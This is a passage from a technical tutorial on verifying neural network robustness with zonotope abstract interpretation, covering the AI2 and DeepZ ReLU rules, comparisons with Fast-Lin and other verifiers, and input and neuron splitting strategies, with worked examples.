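h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂ + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(3x₂ + 1).

The scores of classes A and B are h₁ + 1.1h₂ − 3 and −h₁ + h₂ + 1.2, and the property to verify is that B always wins. B's score minus A's is 4.2 − 2h₁ − 0.1h₂, so a large h₁ could make B lose. The maximum of h₁ is 2, reached only at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. At that point h₂ is 1, and B wins by 0.1.

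Splitting at the first neuron produces a zonotope where h₁ keeps its value and a line where h₁ is 0. Their join contains the point h₁ = 2, h₂ = 2, which no input produces. Both scores are 1.2 at that point, so the proof fails. Neither piece contains an unsafe point, so the powerset with N = 2 proves the property.

### Experiments in 2018

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on the brightening property described earlier, in which a larger δ lets more pixels change. They chose 10 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten categories. They used six values of δ from 0.001 to 0.085, which gave 60 properties per dataset. For each dataset they trained one convolutional network and seven fully connected ones, ranging from 3 layers of 20 neurons (3×20) to 9 layers of 200 (9×200).

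The number of properties proved on the 9×200 networks shows how much the choice of shape matters:

| Network | Boxes | Zonotopes | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 9×200 | 11 | 43 | 60 |
| CIFAR-10 9×200 | 25 | 35 | 60 |

On the MNIST network, boxes proved none of the properties for δ above 0.005, while zonotopes proved at least half at every δ. Polyhedra should have been even more precise, but analysis with them took several days even on the smallest networks.

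The largest networks in the study were convolutional, with up to 53,000 neurons. AI2 took at most a minute and a half per run on MNIST and an hour on CIFAR-10. For MNIST, AI2 proved 80% of the properties with zonotopes and none with boxes at δ = 0.025 and δ = 0.045. The gap was smaller for CIFAR-10, and at the two largest values of δ AI2 proved the same properties with either domain.

The gain from a powerset is harder to determine from the published figures. On the MNIST 9×200 network, the total number of proofs rose only from 43 with one zonotope to 45 with 64 zonotopes. But the same paper reports improvements at four of the six values of δ, which should have added at least four proofs if none were lost at the other two.

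AI2 was compared with Reluplex (2017), then the leading exact solver for ReLU networks. Given enough time, Reluplex either proves a property or finds a counterexample. Both tools had one hour per property. On MNIST networks with up to 600 neurons, they proved roughly the same properties, although Reluplex crashed on some. On the 6×200 network, AI2 with 64 zonotopes proved 57 of the 60 properties and Reluplex proved 3. On the 9×200 network, the counts were 45 and 0. Without a time limit, Reluplex often needed more than 24 hours for properties that AI2 had proved within minutes. But Reluplex also disproved some properties on the 9×200 network by finding counterexamples, which AI2 cannot do.

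These results showed that abstract interpretation could handle networks far beyond the capacity of the exact solver of the time. They are weaker evidence of how often such proofs succeed, because they come from 10 images per dataset and a perturbation that only affects pixels already close to full brightness.

Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare training methods meant to protect networks against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes one step in a direction where small changes to an image are likely to change its label. The steps up to a given size form a line segment, so one generator is enough to represent them. For each of 20 MNIST images, they searched for the largest step size up to which AI2 could prove the whole segment safe. The average was 0.026 for an undefended network. Two defenses that add an FGSM term to the training loss raised it only to 0.031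 and 0.042, while training on a stronger, multi-step version of the attack raised it to 0.209. This ranking applies only to the one direction tested per image, since the proofs do not cover images off the segment.

### Why the method is slow

The time one meet or join takes depends on what the analysis records about the noise symbols. With one interval per symbol, Ghorbal and colleagues report that every operation takes linear or at worst quadratic time in the number of symbols. With polyhedra, computing a variable's bounds requires solving two linear programs, and general-purpose solvers take at least cubic time in the worst case. The join can also add a new symbol for every neuron in the layer, not just the one whose ReLU the analysis is processing, and all later steps must keep track of these symbols.

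The analysis repeats this work for each unstable neuron in a layer. Each meet starts from the zonotope that the previous join produced, so a layer with 200 unstable neurons needs 200 rounds of splitting and joining in sequence. Although the order in which neurons apply their ReLUs doesn't affect the network's output, it can affect the result of the analysis, because an early join may discard a correlation that a later meet could have used.

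Singh and colleagues, including three of AI2's creators, called this ReLU rule slow and imprecise and attributed this to the join. On an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons and L∞ perturbations, they found AI2 significantly slower and less precise than their own analyzer, DeepZ.

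## Handling ReLU with one new error term: the DeepZ method

AI2 needs two meets and a join for every unstable neuron. DeepZ, an analyzer Singh and colleagues presented later in 2018, replaces these operations with a single formula. DeepZ encloses the graph of ReLU between two parallel lines and writes the neuron's output as a scaled and shifted copy of its input, plus one new noise symbol that covers the error.

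### Deriving the rule

Let x be the input of a ReLU neuron, y its output, and l and u the interval bounds of x. Stable neurons stay exact, as in AI2, so the derivation assumes that l < 0 < u.

DeepZ looks for an output of the form

y = λx + constant + (weight)ε_new,

where λ is a slope still to be chosen. In a plane with x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis, the points that satisfy this equation fill a parallelogram. Two of its sides have slope λ, and the other two are vertical, at x = l and x = u. The rule is sound if the parallelogram contains the whole graph of ReLU between l and u. This graph consists of a flat piece from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and a diagonal piece from (0, 0) to (u, u).

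For any slope between 0 and 1, the highest possible lower side is the line y = λx, which touches the graph at the corner (0, 0). (Slopes outside this range only make the parallelogram larger.) The upper side must lie above the graph everywhere, so the vertical gap between the two sides must be at least the largest value of ReLU(x) − λx. ReLU is convex, so this difference is largest at one of the two ends. At x = u it equals (1 − λ)u, and at x = l it equals −λl. The gap is the larger of these two numbers, and the area is the gap times the width u − l:

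A(λ) = (1 − λ) · u · (u − l) if 0 ≤ λ ≤ u/(u − l),
A(λ) = λ · (−l) · (u − l) if u/(u − l) ≤ λ ≤ 1.

The first expression falls as λ grows and the second rises, so the area is least where they meet, at

λ = u/(u − l).

This is the slope of the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the upper side of the parallelogram runs along that line. The gap is now −ul/(u − l). Half of it goes into the constant, which moves the center line midway between the two sides, and the other half becomes the weight of the new symbol. With μ = −ul/(2(u − l)), the rule is

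y = λx + μ + με_new.

For example, if x lies in [−1, 3], then λ is 0.75 and μ is 0.375, so y = 0.75x + 0.375 + 0.375ε_new.

The rule is sound for the whole layer. For any real input to the network, some choice of values for the existing noise symbols reproduces the values of all neurons before the ReLU. For each unstable neuron, ReLU(x) − λx lies between 0 and 2μ, so some value of ε_new in [−1, 1] makes the formula exact. The existing symbols keep their values and the other neurons keep their affine forms, so the rule needs no check against the rest of the layer, unlike the narrowing step in AI2's example.

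The same property lets a program process the neurons of a layer in any order or in parallel, whereas AI2 must handle them in sequence. For a layer with center c and generator matrix G, let D be the diagonal matrix whose entry for each neuron is its λ if the neuron is unstable, 1 if l ≥ 0, and 0 if u ≤ 0. Let m be the vector with μ for each unstable neuron and 0 elsewhere. The new center is Dc + m. The new generator matrix is DG with one extra column per unstable neuron, which contains that neuron's μ in its row and zeros elsewhere. The time per neuron is linear in the number of noise symbols.

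Singh and colleagues also considered minimizing the volume of the whole output zonotope instead of the area for each neuron. They rejected this because it required too much computation. It would also prevent a program from treating the neurons separately.

### The parallelogram and the triangle

At the best slope, the parallelogram has area −ul. The smallest convex set that contains the graph is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which has half that area, −ul/2. The rest of the parallelogram consists of two triangles below the graph. ReLU cannot produce the points in either one, because one contains negative outputs and the other contains outputs smaller than their positive inputs.

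DeepZ uses a parallelogram instead of the tighter triangle because a triangle is not centrally symmetric, so no affine form can describe it. Without affine forms, the analysis would lose its exact and fast rule for linear layers. Constrained zonotopes can cut the parallelogram down to the triangle, but computing a neuron's bounds then requires solving an optimization problem.

The output has interval bounds λl and u. The upper bound is exact, but the lower bound is negative, and ReLU never returns a negative number. For example, if x lies in [−1, 1], then y = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25ε_new has bounds [−0.5, 1].

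These negative values can make stable neurons in later layers appear unstable. Suppose that a neuron in the next layer computes 2y + 0.5. Its true value is at least 0.5, but the zonotope gives the bounds [−0.5, 2.5], so the analysis would approximate its ReLU unnecessarily. PyRAT, the tool by Lemesle and colleagues, reduces this problem by running an interval analysis alongside the zonotope and intersecting the two sets of bounds. The interval bounds of y are [0, 1], so those of 2y + 0.5 are [0.5, 2.5], and the neuron is stable. The intersection is sound because both analyses cover every value the neuron can take. It tightens only the bounds l and u and leaves the affine forms unchanged.

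### What happens to correlations

The rule multiplies every existing weight of the neuron by λ, so the output depends on the same sources of uncertainty as the input, but less strongly. The new symbol contributes the rest of the output's uncertainty, a share of −l/(u − 2l) measured by absolute weights. This share is a fifth for x in [−1, 3] and a third for x in [−1, 1], and it approaches a half as u approaches 0. A neuron that is mostly inactive therefore loses more of its correlation with other neurons than one that is mostly active.

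The sum-and-difference network from the section on linear layers, with a₁ = ε₁ + ε₂ and a₂ = ε₁ − ε₂, shows what happens to the new symbols afterwards. If a ReLU follows each of these neurons, λ and μ are both 0.5, and the outputs are

h₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃
h₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₄.

At this point ε₃ appears only in h₁ and ε₄ only in h₂. The next linear layer spreads them. If it computes the sum and the difference again, the results are

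s = h₁ + h₂ = 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄
t = h₁ − h₂ = ε₂ + 0.5ε₃ − 0.5ε₄.

Both neurons now contain both errors, and later layers can cancel them just as they can cancel input uncertainty. For example, ε₄ cancels in the sum s + t = 2h₁ = 1 + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃.

The true range of s is [0, 2]. The zonotope gives bounds of [−1, 3], and interval arithmetic gives [0, 4]. The zonotope's upper bound is tighter but its lower bound is looser, so intersecting the two intervals gives [0, 3].

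The remaining looseness comes from letting ε₃ and ε₄ vary freely. In the real network, a₁ determines the error of the first ReLU, and a₂ determines the error of the second. For example, suppose two neurons receive the same input x in [−1, 1]. Their outputs are always equal, but each gets its own error symbol, so the analysis bounds their difference by [−0.5, 0.5] instead of exactly 0. Interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1], which is twice as wide.

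*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) lists this loss among the reasons bounds from this kind of method are loose. Each neuron's enclosure uses only that neuron's lower and upper bounds and ignores how neurons in the same layer vary together. The error also accumulates, because loose bounds in an early layer give larger enclosures in later ones.

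### Smallest area, but not always the tightest proof

Singh and colleagues choose the slope that minimizes the enclosure's area in the plane of one neuron's input and output. The property to verify usually concerns several of the network's outputs, so a different enclosure can be better for verifying it.

AI2's three-symbol example is such a case. After the linear layer, the neurons are

x₁ = 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃
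x₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃,

and the goal is to prove that output 2 is never below output 1. The bounds of x₁ are l = −2 and u = 2, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.5. The second neuron is stable. The DeepZ rule gives

y₁ = 0.5 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ − 0.25ε₃ + 0.5ε₄
y₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃,

and therefore

y₂ − y₁ = 1.5 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.75ε₃ − 0.5ε₄.

The absolute weights add up to 2, so the lower bound is −0.5 and the proof fails. AI2's splitting method gives a lower bound of 0 and succeeds.

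A different slope does not help. For a general λ between 0 and 1, let g be the vertical gap between the two sides of the parallelogram, which is the larger of 2(1 − λ) and 2λ. Then

y₂ − y₁ = 2 − g/2 + 0.5(1 − λ)ε₁ − λε₂ + 0.5(1 + λ)ε₃ − (g/2)ε₄,

and the lower bound is 1 − λ − g. For λ up to 0.5, this equals λ − 1, which rises from −1 to −0.5. For larger λ it equals 1 − 3λ, which falls from −0.5 to −2. The best value is −0.5, at exactly the slope that DeepZ uses, so no slope in [0, 1] proves the property.

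AI2 does better here because it keeps the full weight of 0.5 on ε₁ in both outputs, so ε₁ cancels in the difference. DeepZ halves that weight in y₁, so half of the uncertainty from ε₁ remains. AI2's final zonotope also has a smaller area in the plane of the two outputs, 4 compared with 5 for DeepZ's. The exact outputs for the zonotope before the ReLU fill an area of 3.

In other cases, changing the slope is enough. The following table applies three slopes to a single neuron whose input x lies in [−1, 1]:

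| Slope λ | Area | Bounds of y | Bounds of y − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] |
| 0.5 (DeepZ) | 1 | [−0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 1] |
| 1 | 2 | [−1, 2] | [0, 1] |
| True range | | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

A slope of 0 gives the exact range of y but loses all dependence on x, while a slope of 1 gives the exact range of y − x but the loosest range of y. DeepZ's slope is a compromise that doesn't depend on the property being verified, which suits a single pass through the network. Some tools instead search for the slopes that work best for a given property.

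### Max pooling through ReLU

A good ReLU rule also offers another way to handle max pooling, because the maximum of two numbers is

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

Lemesle and colleagues use this identity to rewrite pooling layers as convolutions and ReLUs before the analysis. A 2 × 2 patch takes two rounds of pairwise maxima.

Suppose that a is ε₁ and b is ε₂. The difference a − b has bounds [−2, 2], and the DeepZ rule turns the maximum into

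0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃, with bounds [−1, 2].

For the same pair, AI2's join gives the exact bounds but loses the dependence on both pixels. The ReLU version keeps half of the dependence on each pixel, but its upper bound is too high by 1.

The form of the identity affects how tight the bounds are. An earlier tool, DNNV, used max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b), which is equally correct for numbers. The last two terms together equal b, but in a zonotope analysis each adds a new symbol if b can have either sign. In the example, this widens the bounds from [−1, 2] to [−1.5, 2.5].

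### Sigmoid and tanh

The same construction covers sigmoid and tanh, the smooth S-shaped functions that were common in networks before ReLU. For such a function f on [l, u], Singh and colleagues choose the parallelogram with the least area among those whose output bounds are exactly f(l) and f(u). Its slope is the smaller of the function's slopes at the two ends, λ = min(f′(l), f′(u)), and the output is y = λx + μ₁ + μ₂ε_new, with μ₁ = (f(u) + f(l) − λ(u + l))/2 and μ₂ = (f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l))/2. Another option is to use the slope of the chord between the end points, m = (f(u) − f(l))/(u − l). PyRAT does this for sigmoid, and *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does it for the tanh layers of a network in a drone controller. If f(x) − mx ranges from e₁ to e₂, the output is y = mx + (e₁ + e₂)/2 + ((e₂ − e₁)/2)ε_new. For tanh on [−1, 1], the minimum-slope rule gives λ ≈ 0.42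 and a new symbol with a weight of 0.34, while the chord rule gives m ≈ 0.76 and a weight of 0.08. The chord rule keeps much more of the correlation with the input, but its output bounds are about ±0.84 instead of the exact ±0.76. Both rules add a new symbol for every neuron whose input is uncertain, because these functions have no straight pieces on which a neuron could be stable.

### Tests in 2018

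Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on L∞ balls around the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, with a limit of ten minutes per run. The networks ranged from 610 to 88,500 hidden units and included convolutional and residual ones. All analyses ran on ordinary processors. For the largest networks, the results were as follows, with δ as the radius of the ball:

| Network | Hidden units | δ | Verified | Average time |
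|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| MNIST, residual | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

On the network with 34,688 units, the time more than triples between δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.3. Larger input sets make more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds a symbol that all later layers must process.

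The high percentages depend on how the networks were trained. All the networks in the table were trained with DiffAI, a method by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev that rewards networks for having outputs that abstract interpretation can bound tightly. The reviewer who asked about the triangle also pointed out that networks trained to be verifiable are much easier to verify than others. The 97% for 88,500 units is therefore evidence that DeepZ can process a network of that size, but little evidence of how often it would succeed on one with ordinary training.

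Training against attacks, without any term for provability, also increased the number of properties proved in some cases. On a fully connected MNIST network with 3,010 hidden units that was trained against a multi-step attack, DeepZ proved 95% of the properties at δ = 0.04. On the CIFAR-10 network of the same design, such training barely changed the number proved.

For sigmoid and tanh, the results varied with the network. On a fully connected MNIST network trained against attacks, DeepZ proved 74% of the properties at δ = 0.03 with either function. On a convolutional network at δ = 0.1, it proved 82% with sigmoid and 33% with tanh. The tanh network may be less robust, or its robustness may be harder to prove. Another reviewer suggested running attacks on the same images to tell these apart, since every successful attack shows that no proof exists. The published results count only proofs,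 so the share of failures due to loose bounds is unknown.

### Why DeepZ and Fast-Lin agree

The closest competitor was Fast-Lin, a verifier presented in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018). On the MNIST network with 610 hidden units, DeepZ had the same precision as Fast-Lin and was up to 2.5 times as fast. The paper describes Fast-Lin without mentioning zonotopes. For each neuron, Fast-Lin computes a lower and an upper bound on the neuron's value, each a linear function of the network's input. It finds them by working backward through the layers and replacing each ReLU with a linear bound.

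The two methods nevertheless compute the same numbers. As Salman and colleagues explain, Fast-Lin also encloses an unstable ReLU between two lines of slope u/(u − l). Consider a later neuron in which the output y of some ReLU has total weight a, after all the layers in between. In DeepZ, the lower bound of that neuron takes the smallest value of a(λx + μ + με_new) over all values of ε_new, which is

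aλx + aμ − |a|μ.

If a is positive, this equals aλx, which is a times the lower line. If a is negative, it equals a(λx + 2μ), which is a times the upper line. Fast-Lin makes the same substitution explicitly, using the lower line where the weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative. Because the two lines are parallel, the choice of line does not affect the weights passed back to earlier layers. Both methods start with the same bounds in the first layer, so they obtain the same bounds in the second, and so on to the output.

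Fast-Lin runs a new backward pass for each layer whose bounds it computes, so its number of steps grows quadratically with the number of layers. DeepZ makes one forward pass but carries a growing list of noise symbols. The speed advantage was measured by comparing two particular programs on one small network, so it may not hold elsewhere. Unlike Fast-Lin, DeepZ also accounts for rounding errors.

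Several groups reached this enclosure by different routes. Singh and colleagues minimized its area. The Fast-Lin paper uses the parallel lines because they are quick to compute. It also notes that Wong and Kolter had obtained the same layer-by-layer procedure from the dual of a linear program, an equivalent problem in which each constraint becomes a variable. Neurify, another verifier from 2018, uses the same two lines.

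### How loose the bounds are

Since the bounds are identical, measurements of Fast-Lin's precision are also evidence about DeepZ's. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (2020) compared the radius that Fast-Lin could certify around an input with the radius found by a geometric search that ran for 60 seconds. Fast-Lin always finished within two seconds, but its radius on a typical input was only 4% to 69% of the slower method's, depending on the network. These networks differ from those in DeepZ's own tests, but the results show that when a fast method fails to prove robustness, a slower one may still succeed.

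Replacing the parallelogram with the triangle improves certification less than the difference in area would lead one to expect. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds obtainable when every ReLU has its own triangle. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, these bounds certified only slightly larger radii than Wong and Kolter's method. The smallest perturbations that attacks found were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radii. The true robust radius lies between the two, so weak attacks may account for part of this gap. But the triangle is already the tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU, so most of the possible improvement must come from considering several neurons together or splitting the problem into cases.

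An improvement that takes less computation is to drop the requirement that the two lines be parallel. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) found that DeepZ can lose significant precision at larger perturbations, and presented DeepPoly as a more precise successor. DeepPoly keeps the same upper line but chooses y = 0 or y = x as the lower one, whichever gives the smaller area. For x in [−1, 3], the line y = x gives an area of 2, compared with 3 for the parallelogram. The resulting shape is a triangle, so DeepPoly stores linear inequalities instead of noise symbols. On the sum-and-difference network, it bounds s by [0, 3] without a separate interval analysis. Salman and colleagues' results suggest that such changes increase the certified radius only modestly, but even a small increase can make verification succeed for images close to the limit.

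The DeepZ rule is still used where an analysis needs an actual zonotope. PyRAT applies it to unstable ReLUs, Athavale and colleagues build on it to compare two runs of a network, and *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) calls its zonotope enclosure of ReLU the standard one. PyRAT came second in the 2024 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, but it combines zonotopes with other domains and case splitting, so its ranking does not measure the DeepZ rule alone.

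## Checking the property, and what to try when the proof fails

After the last layer, the analysis has one affine form for each score. To prove local robustness, it must show that the original label's score is higher than every other score at every point of the output zonotope.

### The final check

Comparing the scores' interval bounds is not enough, because this discards the noise symbols that the scores share. Lemesle and colleagues give an example in which the property is y₀ ≤ y₁ and the outputs are

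y₀ = −2 + 3ε₁ + 2ε₂
y₁ = ε₁ + 2ε₂.

The bounds are [−7, 3] for y₀ and [−3, 3] for y₁. They overlap, so they prove nothing. In the difference, the ε₂ terms cancel:

y₀ − y₁ = −2 + 2ε₁, with bounds [−4, 0].

The difference is never positive, which proves the property.

For a classifier with original label k, the check computes one such difference for every other label j. With center c and generator matrix G, the lowest value of label k's score minus label j's is

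(c_k − c_j) − Σᵢ |G_ki − G_ji|,

and the proof succeeds if this number is positive for every j. Wu and colleagues use the general form of the formula, which gives the exact minimum of any linear function over a zonotope. Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022), in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*, print it with a plus sign before the sum. That gives the maximum, and a program that copied it would accept false proofs.

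PyRAT, the tool by Lemesle and colleagues, computes the differences in a linear layer that it adds to the end of the network. Verifiers often summarize the outcome in one number, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines as the degree to which the over-approximation satisfies the specification. For a classifier, this number can be the smallest lower bound.

Other properties describe an unsafe set by several inequalities that must all hold at once. *Out of the Shadows* notes that showing one of these inequalities fails everywhere on the output zonotope is enough to prove safety. For robustness, the check must instead exclude every other label, because any of them could have the highest score.

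### One network from start to finish

The sum-and-difference network from the previous section is small enough to try every remedy on. For x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1], it computes

s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and the DeepZ rule gave

s = 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄,

with bounds [−1, 3], compared with [0, 4] for intervals and a true range of [0, 2].

Each method can prove something that the other cannot. The zonotope bounds prove that s is at most 3.5, and the interval bounds prove that s is at least −0.5. But the property s ≤ 2.5 is also true, and even the intersection of the two does not prove it. The available remedies give these bounds:

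| Method | Bounds on s | Proves s ≤ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | [−1, 3] | no |
| Zonotope and intervals | [0, 3] | no |
| Zonotope with optimized slopes | [0, 3] | no |
| Zonotope, x₁ split at 0 | [−2/3, 8/3] | no |
| Zonotope, x₁ split at 0 and 0.5 | [−2/3, 2.4] | yes |
| Both neurons split | [0, 2] | yes |
| Linear program | [0, 3] | no |
| Mixed-integer program | [0, 2] | yes |
| Exact ReLUs on a two-dimensional zonotope | [0, 2] | yes |

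### Is the bound loose or the property false?

No remedy can prove a false property, so it makes sense to look for a counterexample first. Charon, a verifier by Anderson and colleagues, starts with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves an input in the direction that most reduces the original label's lead and keeps it inside the input set. Charon found counterexamples for 123 of 585 robustness problems, so at least a fifth of the properties were false. On the same problems, Reluplex found one counterexample, and ReluVal, which splits the input set but does not search for counterexamples separately, found none.

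The zonotope can also be used to find candidate counterexamples. *Out of the Shadows* takes the noise-symbol values that produce an extreme point of the output zonotope and runs the network on the corresponding input. In the example, s reaches its upper bound at ε₁ = 1, and ε₂ has no weight, so it can be set to 0. The input (1, 0) gives s = 2, which refutes the property s ≤ 1.5 but not s ≤ 2.5.

Only running the original network can confirm a counterexample. In VNN-COMP, the verifier competition, a tool that claims a violation has to supply the input. The organizers then run the network on this input themselves (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A failed search does not prove the property, but the largest value it finds is a lower bound on the maximum of s. Here that lower bound is 2, and the zonotope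 gives an upper bound of 3.

The next step is to find the layer where the analysis loses the most precision. To help with this, PyRAT can record the width of the bounds and the number of noise symbols at each layer. Because large weights also widen the true range, the ratio of the computed width to the width observed on many sampled inputs is a better measure than the computed width alone. In the example, the ReLU inputs have a computed and true width of 4, while the ReLU outputs have a computed width of 3 and a true width of 2, so the loss starts at the ReLUs.

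A second measure groups the noise symbols by the layer that introduced them and adds up their absolute weights in the final affine form. For s, the input symbols contribute 1 and the ReLU errors another 1. In a deep network, the layer with the largest total is a good place to start, although its errors may be large only because an earlier layer's bounds were loose.

### Intersecting with interval bounds

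The remedy that takes the least computation is to keep the tighter of the zonotope and interval bounds for each neuron, as described in the previous section. It adds so little computation that PyRAT does it by default.

Jordan and colleagues prove that such bounds can also improve the zonotope. If part of the zonotope lies outside the box, there is a ReLU rule that covers all outputs from inside the box with a zonotope strictly smaller than DeepZ's. The box can come from any sound method, but they report that boxes from plain interval analysis bring very little improvement, so this remedy helps most when a stronger method supplies the box.

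### Optimizing the slopes

The DeepZ rule is sound for any slope λ, as long as the weight of the new symbol covers the resulting error. Gradient descent can therefore adjust all the slopes to improve the final bound. Every intermediate result is a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

In the example, suppose that both neurons use the same slope λ between 0 and 1. The bounds on s are then

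lower: −2λ
upper: 4 − 2λ if λ ≤ 0.5, and 6λ if λ ≥ 0.5.

A slope of 0 gives the best lower bound, which is the exact value 0. A slope of 0.5 gives the best upper bound, which is 3. No single slope gives both, so a program has to optimize the two bounds separately.

Most work on slope optimization uses linear bounds instead of zonotopes. The upper line over an unstable ReLU stays fixed, and the lower line is y = αx. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes α as a parameter between 0 and 1 that the verifier can optimize. A zonotope allows less freedom because its two lines must be parallel, so a slope change that improves one bound can worsen the other.

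No choice of slopes can prove s ≤ 2.5 in either form. At the input (1, 0), both ReLUs receive 1 and return 1, but the triangle that encloses each ReLU on [−2, 2] also allows an output of 1.5, so the two triangles together allow s = 3. This triangle is the tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU, so any method that encloses the two neurons separately and keeps these input bounds must also allow s = 3. Proving an upper bound below 3 requires tighter input bounds or a method that considers the neurons together.

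### Splitting the inputs

Splitting divides the input set into pieces and analyzes each one separately. If the proof succeeds for every piece, it holds for the whole set. For x₁ in [0, 1], the affine form is x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁, and both ReLU inputs have bounds [−1, 2]. The slope is 2/3 and μ is 1/3, so

s = 4/3 + (2/3)ε₁ + (1/3)ε₃ + (1/3)ε₄, with bounds [0, 8/3].

For x₁ in [−1, 0], the ReLU inputs have bounds [−2, 1]. The slope is 1/3, μ is again 1/3, and

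s = 1/3 + (1/3)ε₁ + (1/3)ε₃ + (1/3)ε₄, with bounds [−2/3, 4/3].

The analysis proves s ≤ 2.5 on the second piece but not yet on the first. Splitting the first piece at 0.5 gives upper bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, which completes the proof.

The choice of which input to split affects the bounds. Splitting x₂ at 0 gives [−1, 8/3], which leaves the lower bound unchanged. PyRAT estimates each input's influence from the input's width and its weights in the output's affine form. In the example, ε₁ has weight 1 in s and ε₂ has weight 0, so this rule picks x₁.

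*Out of the Shadows* (2025) reduces the number of splits by discarding inputs that are already safe. The input and output zonotopes share noise symbols, so a condition on the output is also a condition on the input. A violation of s ≤ 2.5 would require

1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄ > 2.5.

The error symbols can contribute at most 1, so a violation would require ε₁, and therefore x₁, to be greater than 0.5. A second analysis restricted to x₁ in [0.5, 1] gives the upper bound 2.4, so no violation exists. The proof takes two analyses, compared with five when halving the pieces one by one. In a larger network, the method repeats this step and combines it with splitting. It uses only matrix operations, so a graphics processor can handle many pieces at once.

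### Splitting the neurons

A verifier can instead split an unstable neuron by the sign of its input, as AI2 does, so that the neuron no longer needs an error symbol. AI2 usually joins the two cases again, but a branch-and-bound verifier keeps them separate and splits further only where the proof fails.

In the example, splitting only the first neuron leaves the upper bound at 3. Splitting both gives four cases, in which s equals 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 0. Under each case's sign conditions, the exact range of s lies inside [0, 2].

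Neuron splitting can therefore prove s ≤ 2, but repeatedly halving the range of x₁ cannot, because the piece next to x₁ = 1 always has an upper bound slightly above 2. For ReLU networks, splitting all unstable neurons eventually proves or disproves any property, but n unstable neurons can lead to 2ⁿ cases. The analysis must also record the sign conditions, which PyRAT stores as the constraints of a constrained zonotope.

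Lemesle and colleagues compared both kinds of splitting on three sets of problems from VNN-COMP, with limits of 60 to 116 seconds per property. The table gives the number of properties proved:

| Method | LinearizeNN, 4 inputs | ACAS Xu, 5 inputs | CIFAR-100, 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope, no splitting | 3 of 60 | 4 of 186 | 0 of 100 |
| Constrained zonotope, no splitting | 10 | 42 | 8 |
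| Constrained zonotope, inputs split | 58 | 138 | 8 |
| Constrained zonotope, neurons split | 19 | 83 | 32 |

Input splitting works well when the network has few inputs, and plain zonotopes benefit almost as much. With input splitting, they proved 58 properties on LinearizeNN and 133 on ACAS Xu. For images, splitting on one pixel changes very little, while splitting on one neuron restricts many pixels together.

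### Choosing what to split

A program can also learn where to split. In 2019, Anderson and colleagues trained Charon's policy on 12 properties of an ACAS Xu network. The policy takes four numbers as input: the distance from the center of the input region to the best point found by the counterexample search, the original label's lead at that point, the size of the gradient there, and the average width of the region. It then chooses whether to use intervals or zonotopes, how many zonotopes to track separately, and where to split next. For one small network, Charon failed to prove the property on the square [0.3, 0.7]², so it split the square at x₁ = 0.5. It proved the left half and completed the proof after splitting the right half once more.

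The test set had 602 brightening properties on seven image networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Charon solved 84.7% more problems than a reimplementation of AI2 that used single zonotopes, and 59.7% more than one that used up to 64 zonotopes. Some of this gain comes from counterexamples, which AI2 cannot find. With the convolutional network excluded, Charon solved 2.6 times as many problems as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex. Among properties that hold, ReluVal solved 35–70% of those that Charon solved. Anderson and colleagues credit the learned policy, but Charon and ReluVal also use different abstract domains, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning.

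Splitting has since become standard. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) states that most modern verifiers combine it with bound propagation. Recent work tries to reduce the number of cases. To choose which neuron to split, PyRAT multiplies the weight of each neuron's error symbol in the output by an estimate of how much fixing that neuron's sign would help. This is fast, but it ignores the effect on later neurons. *Counterexample Guided Branching* uses counterexamples to choose the neuron. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) addresses the order in which a verifier visits the cases. Order matters most when the property is false, because one counterexample ends the search, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

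### Tightening neuron bounds with a solver

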